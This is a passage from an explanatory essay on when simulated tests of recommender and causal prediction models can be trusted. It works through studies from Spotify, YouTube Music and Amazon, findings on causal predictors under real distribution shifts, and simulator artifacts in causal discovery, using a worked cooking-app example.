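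2. The company's change alters the same equation as the simulated shift, in roughly the same way.
3. Whatever the simulator holds fixed also stays fixed in the app.
4. The ranking is not an accident of how somebody built the simulator.

The researcher can settle the first premise by running the simulator for longer. In the KuaiRand test described earlier, Felekis and colleagues used 100 random seeds, and the gap between the two models under the shift was about 30 times the margin of error. The other three premises are about the app and its users, so more simulated data cannot support them.

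### From a simulated shift to live listeners

The Spotify study is a rare case in which the same method went through simulated shifts and then a live test. The method starts from the suspicion that a recommender's logs contain misleading correlations between tracks and listeners. Some features of a track affect whether a person enjoys it. Others have no effect but are correlated with the kind of person who hears it, because an earlier recommender matched them. Felekis and colleagues train the model's internal description of a track, $g(T)$, to maximise

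$$J(g)=I(g(T);Y\mid Z)-\lambda\,I(g(T);Z),$$

where $Z$ describes the listener and $Y$ is the response. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term rewards a description that helps to predict the response of a known listener. The second penalises a description that reveals who the listener is. If the irrelevant features add nothing to the prediction but do reveal something about the listener, the best description leaves them out.

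The smallest test used a linear simulator with ten numbers for the user and ten for the item. Only five of the item's numbers affected the outcome. The test redrew the other five and measured how far each model's prediction moved. The standard model's predictions moved at every noise level, while the new model's hardly moved. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary data.

The models in that simulator receive everything about the user that matters, so the irrelevant numbers add no information about the outcome. A standard model with enough data and training would learn to ignore them. In the cooking app, by contrast, interest is missing from the data, and no amount of training on the logs would turn $1.5X$ into $X$.

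The KuaiRand test had 27,285 real users and 7,583 real videos. The invented video feature took 16 values, and in training it usually matched one part of the formula for the user's clicks. These are the AUC scores for all five methods:

| Method | Feature correlated with users | Feature random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.7249 | 0.6914 |
| DCCL, an earlier method against popularity bias | 0.7248 | 0.6912 |
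| Reweighting with the true probabilities | 0.7079 | 0.7078 |
| Training with the feature randomised | 0.7243 | 0.7243 |
| New method | 0.7218 | 0.7212 |

Reweighting and randomised training both require information about how the feature was assigned. Without that information, the new method still achieved about 90% of the gain from randomised training under the shift. DCCL produced no gain, probably because it targets a different bias.

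The row for randomised training also shows that the shortcut barely helped on ordinary data. A model without it lost only 0.0006, so robustness required almost no loss of ordinary performance. In the cooking app, by contrast, giving up exposure as a clue to interest raises the ordinary error from 1.5 to 2. Felekis and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can't remove a dependence that runs only through unrecorded causes.

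In the live test on personalised playlists, described in the first section, track streams rose by 0.75% (95% interval 0.54% to 0.96%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Minutes played rose by 0.50%. The old and new models were the same size, and the gains were of the same order of magnitude as those from an earlier complete rebuild of the ranking model.

The simulated shifts correctly predicted which model would do better, but this is one comparison between two models, and a guess would have been right half the time. No one could have calculated the 0.75% from the AUC scores. The penalty may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the simulated shift, for example by preventing overfitting. During training, the mutual information between the descriptions of tracks and listeners fell to at most a fifth of the old model's. This is consistent with the intended explanation, but it doesn't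 show that the drop produced the extra streams.

To find out whether simulated scores generally predict live gains, researchers would have to test many models both in simulation and live, and publish the failures too. Google and Amazon have checked the slightly different question of whether simulated users respond to a change as real users do.

### Simulated forecasts and real experiments

New users of YouTube Music can choose some artists they like before they start listening. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) simulates this step with neural networks trained on the logs of an existing rule for choosing which artists to show. It estimates each person's real taste from what they played in the weeks after signing up. This estimate is a fair substitute for the latent variable, but one that an outside researcher would not have.

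They then forecast the effect of a new rule that favoured artists the user was likely to select. The table compares the forecast with a live experiment and with the figures after launch, for one country and one device type. All changes are relative to the old rule, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
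| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did on both measures. This is good evidence for the third premise in this setting, since people selected artists under the new rule much as the model of their old behaviour implied. (The launch figures come from a comparison of logs before and after, so they assume that nothing else changed.)

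Hsu and colleagues count the narrower intervals as an advantage of simulation, but those intervals reflect only random variation between simulated users. Simulating a hundred times as many users would make them ten times narrower, even if the simulator were wrong. With enough users, the rival cooking simulator's forecast of 4.5 units of watching at an exposure of 3 would have an interval close to zero width, although the true average is 3 units.

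A second comparison involved three versions of another rule. The simulation ranked them in the same order as the launch data, while only one of three smaller experiments did. This is limited evidence, because a random ordering would match the launch data one time in six and every interval included zero. The smaller experiments were also subsets of the launch data, which Hsu and colleagues had divided by period.

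They expect such forecasts to work if the training logs contain enough variety and the new rule is "not radically different" from the old ones. Switching from a personalised feed to a random one could easily fail the second condition.

Amazon's evidence comes from many more experiments and is less encouraging. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) revisits 67 finished comparisons of marketing material, such as two versions of a banner. For each comparison, a general-purpose language model simulated 1,000 real customers from their profiles, predicting whether each would click on either version.

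The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of cases, with a standard error of 6 points. When the results were sorted into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulated and real verdicts matched 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, a difference of little more than one standard error. The simulated customers reacted far too strongly, and the average error was several times the size of a typical real effect.

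To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated the weeks before each experiment, when the real behaviour was already known, and fitted a curve from simulated to real clicks. In 16 of the experiments, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, after allowing for noise in the real results. However, the real effects were mostly tiny, so any correction that shrank the forecasts towards zero would have removed much of the error. The curve also keeps the simulated responses in the same order, so it will seldom change which banner wins, whereas a researcher choosing between two predictors mainly needs to know which one is better.

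### Real shifts that did not favour causal models

The second premise, that real shifts alter the same mechanisms a benchmark alters, has less support. Many simulated tests randomise or disturb the inputs but leave the outcome's equation unchanged, which favours causal models. Nastl and Hardt tested whether such models also do better under naturally occurring shifts in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

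They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different domains, such as different groups of people. For every task they made a strict list of features that almost certainly cause the outcome and a longer list of arguable causes. For diabetes, the strict list included education, sex and former smoking. They counted obesity as only an arguable cause, because diabetes and its treatment also affect weight, and they classed high blood pressure as a consequence of diabetes.

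Within error bars, models trained on all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the original and the new domain. Restricting models to causes did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains, and in seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all features than with the strict list of causes. Even adding consequences of the outcome improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that included them. Methods built to find stable relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than standard models trained on the arguable causes.

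Part of this result comes from how short the strict lists were. The list for hospital mortality had 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks the models trained on the strict lists mostly just predicted the more common answer. The longer lists did much better. In the XGBoost results of Reddy and colleagues, given earlier, the arguable causes alone reached 76.7% under shift, almost matching the 77.0% with every column. So the data show that discarding plausible causes hurts performance and that discarding the remaining features brings no benefit, but not that those remaining features add much.

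Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. If the data contain every direct cause of the outcome, and the new domain results from interventions on the features alone, then

$$E_{\text{test}}[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))]\;\le\;\min_\theta\,\sup_{Q}\,E_Q[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))].$$

The left side is the causal model's expected loss in the new domain. The right side is the lowest worst-case loss any model can achieve over all such interventions $Q$, however large. This limits the causal model's loss, but another model can still have a lower loss in any particular domain, and often will when the shift is mild. In their own simulations, causal features gave the best results only when the shift was strong. They argue that ordinary tabular data rarely meets the theory's conditions.

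They also suggest why using all the features might work. If domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs (pure covariate shift), the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This assumption becomes more plausible as the data include more of what affects the outcome.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to shifts in hidden common causes, for which non-causal features can act as proxies. They proved that such features reduce the conditional shift under certain assumptions. In a simulation with a known hidden cause, each additional proxy lowered the error.

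The recipe searches from the earlier example, $W$, show how much this can matter in the cooking app. They reflect interest but have no effect on watching. A model trained on exposure and searches learns

$$\tfrac43X+\tfrac13W.$$

When the feed becomes random but exposure keeps its old variance, its error rises from 1.33 to 1.78, which is still below the causal predictor's 2. So the causal predictor has the lower error under a random feed only if nobody has recorded the searches. A simulator that omits a column the real model uses can therefore rank models wrongly, even if all its equations are right.

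A better way to use the searches is to predict $X+\tfrac12W$. The error is 1.5 however the app sets exposure, because this predictor uses the searches to estimate interest and uses exposure only for its effect on the outcome. The searches don't cause the outcome, but whether a feature is a cause matters less here than whether the coming change will break its relation to the outcome.

More recent work uses causal structure as a guide without discarding every feature outside a fixed list. *CAFE* (2026), a method for constructing new features, lost a quarter to a third as much performance under simulated shifts as the strongest correlation-based methods. On real US census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance across three changes of state or year. In two of those three shifts, a correlation-based rival did worse than a model using the raw columns. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable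 Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing features whose usefulness varies little between environments improves predictions under shift, on both synthetic and real tables. Neither result directly contradicts Nastl and Hardt, because both methods pick or build features by how they perform, not from a strict list of known causes.

The cooking researcher could also reply that states or patient groups can differ in many mechanisms at once, including the one that produces the outcome. When a company randomises its feed, it deliberately changes one equation, which is much closer to the intervention in the theory. The results on the 16 tasks are a good reason to doubt that causal models are generally more robust, but a weaker reason to doubt that they are more robust to this particular redesign.

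### Patterns that exist only in the simulator

The fourth premise can fail without anyone noticing. In causal discovery, a program tries to infer the arrows of a causal graph from data. Researchers usually test these programs on simulated data because they know the true arrows. Several methods had done surprisingly well on such tests, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the way the data were simulated left clues to the true arrows.

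In a typical simulator, each variable has its own noise on top of the variation from its causes, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. In the cooking simulator, the variances are 1 for interest, 2 for exposure and 6 for watching. Sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

Some discovery methods use this pattern through their measure of fit. For two variables, they compare the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance left in the effect once the cause is known:

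| Direction | Score in original units | Watching in units ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure causes watching | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 0.015 = 2.015 |
| Watching causes exposure | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 0.06 + 0.5 = 0.56 |

The method chooses the direction with the lower score, which is the correct direction in the original units. If someone records watching in units ten times larger, the method reverses the arrow, even though nothing about the users has changed.

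Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs. They then wrote a deliberately simple method, which sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and found that it matched the leading methods. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the leading methods no longer recovered the graph.

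Rescaling easily removes that clue, but they found that simulated data can also contain a usable pattern in the covariances, which rescaling doesn't remove. The negative correlations that *CausalProfiler* produced, described earlier, are a similar accident. A sensible precaution is to include a crude method that could succeed only by exploiting quirks of the simulator. If it performs about as well as the sophisticated methods, the benchmark is probably rewarding something its designers didn't intend.

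With language models as simulated users, the accident may be which model plays the user. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SimRec*, trained a shopping assistant through conversations with a simulated customer. Their main score measures how near the top of its search results the right products appear. Training raised it from 32.23 to 35.42. They then changed only the language model that played the customer:

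| Simulated customer | Ranking score | Final recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.42 | 24.08% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34.41 | 22.42% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.93 | 26.42% |

The ranking scores span 2.5 points, compared with a gain of 3.2 from training. Zhang and colleagues reported these variations only for their own assistant, so the table doesn't show that rival assistants would change rank. But with the usual simulated customer, their assistant led its closest competitor, an untrained GLM-5.1, by 0.43 points, which means little because a different customer can move a score by 1 or 1.5.

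### When a method and its test share an assumption

de Vassimon Manela and colleagues report a simulation in which the true effect of a treatment is linear. They shifted the background variables between training and test. Linear regression continued to estimate the effect well, and two more flexible methods got worse. That is what anyone would expect, because linear regression assumes the very shape that the simulator uses. In a simulator with a curved effect, the straight line could have gone badly wrong outside the training range.

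Yu and colleagues' structured model of listening sessions had a similar advantage, since it used the same decay formula as its simulator. In the Spotify study, the KuaiRand test also shares an assumption with the method, which penalises track features that reveal the listener. The test adds a feature that only reveals the listener. Felekis and colleagues say that their click formula is not meant to be realistic.

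A simulated test can still be useful when it shares an assumption with the method being tested. If the method fails even when its own assumptions hold, there is a fault in the code, the training or the theory, and that is much easier to find out in a simulator. But success in the simulator isn't evidence for the assumption. It only supports the claim that model A beats model B if the world works as the simulator assumes. Evidence that the world does work that way has to come from elsewhere, such as Spotify's live test.

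One way to spot the problem is to ask whether someone could have predicted the winner from the benchmark's design alone. As an earlier section showed, the causal predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error in the cooking app example once the test set includes a randomised condition. Running that benchmark would confirm the algebra without providing any evidence about real viewers. A result is more informative when the simulator's builder didn't know which methods it would test, or when a method wins despite violating some of the simulator's assumptions.

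### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

The standard model's failure in the KuaiRand test shows that this kind of model will use a meaningless shortcut if the logs contain one. This matters in practice only if real logs contain such a shortcut and a real change breaks it, so failure under an absurd shift is no reason to reject a model.

Even a long run of passes proves less. Suppose a model passes 300 shifts drawn at random from a generator. If it failed on more than 1% of the generator's shifts, the probability of 300 straight passes would be less than 5%, so its true failure rate is probably below 1%. But that rate applies only to shifts the generator produces. The causal predictor would pass 300 or even 3 million changes to the exposure equation, with an error of exactly 2 each time, but its error is 6 after the baking contest, which changes interest instead.

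When a model fails, the researcher can therefore look for the responsible correlation in whatever real data are available. If it passes, there is nothing specific to look for, and the only way to learn more is to try a different kind of shift.

### Rival simulators

Using several simulators reduces dependence on any one of them, but it helps little unless they differ in a relevant way. Ten simulators with different noise and the same assumption about interest are little better than one. Language models trained on much the same text may also share errors, and Hut and Masoero warn that even the responses within one simulation may be correlated because a single model produces them all.

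The most useful rivals fit the logs equally well but respond differently to the intervention. The cooking app example has a family of such rivals, which differ in the strength of interest, $c$. Under a random feed, the observational predictor's error minus the causal predictor's is $c-0.5$. If the researcher considers any $c$ from 0 to 1.5 possible, the causal predictor's error could be at most 0.5 higher than the observational predictor's, but it could also be up to 1 lower. This gives a cautious researcher a reason to prefer the causal predictor without knowing $c$. Someone who thinks $c$ is probably close to 0 could reasonably choose the observational predictor.

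### Shift ranges fixed in advance

Which method performs best can depend on the range of shifts tested as well as on the simulator. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests on medical data with added misleading correlations. Methods designed for robustness had a significant advantage over ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. In that case, ordinary models relied on it completely and did worse than chance when it reversed. Even then, the robust methods did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation. A benchmark with only extreme or only moderate correlations would therefore give a misleading estimate of how much the robust methods help.

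In the cooking app, the ranking of the two predictors also depends on the range of values over which we average the error for $a$, the weight of interest in the exposure equation. The observational predictor's average error is 1.83 from 0 to 1, which is lower than the causal predictor's 2, but rises to 2.33 from −1 to 1, which is higher than the causal predictor's. Someone who had already seen the results could easily defend either range.

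The researcher should choose the range of simulated changes, and record the reasons for it, before running any model. The company's past changes to its feed would be a good basis if they are known. If they aren't, reporting the whole error curve is safer than reporting an average, because readers can then apply their own view of which changes are likely. Fixing the range in advance prevents the researcher from choosing it to suit the results, though it can still be wrong.

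### A small experiment as an anchor

A little real experimental data can do more than a great many simulated users. Suppose that the company randomises exposure for just 100 people, keeping the variance at 2. The slope of watching on exposure then estimates the causal effect, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{100\times 2}}=0.1.$$

The original simulator implies a slope of 1 and its rival a slope of 1.5, so the experiment separates them by five standard errors.

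The researcher could also use the 100 people to compare the two predictors directly, but the comparison would be less decisive, because the expected difference in squared error is 0.5 and its standard error is about 0.21. It would also apply only to a random feed. With the slope, the researcher can use the simulator to calculate the errors for a feed that only halves the weight of interest, which the company has never tried. To match the logs, the simulator must satisfy $b+\tfrac12c=1.5$, where $b$ is the effect of exposure, so a slope of 1 gives $c=1$.

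This relies on the rest of the simulator being right, and the experiment can test part of that too. Suppose viewers respond to the rule itself, as in the earlier example, and 30% of the effect of exposure disappears when they know the feed is random. The measured slope will be 0.7, and the researcher would wrongly infer that $c=1.6$. But if $c$ were 1.6, the variance of watching around the fitted line would be 2.78, and in the experiment it will be about 2. A few hundred people would usually be enough to detect the difference.

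Hut and Masoero anchored their simulation to real records from before each experiment. Those records are easier to get than experimental ones and can correct an exaggerated level of activity. But they can't show how people respond to something new, because nobody had seen it yet.

An outside researcher can't randomise a company's feed, and would need results from the company's own A/B tests. KuaiRand's randomly inserted videos could anchor a simulator of the app they came from, but an app with a different feed and different viewers might need its own anchor. Short experiments also miss slow effects. If a random feed gradually bored people until they stopped opening the app, two weeks of data could show a stable slope and still give a poor forecast for the following year.
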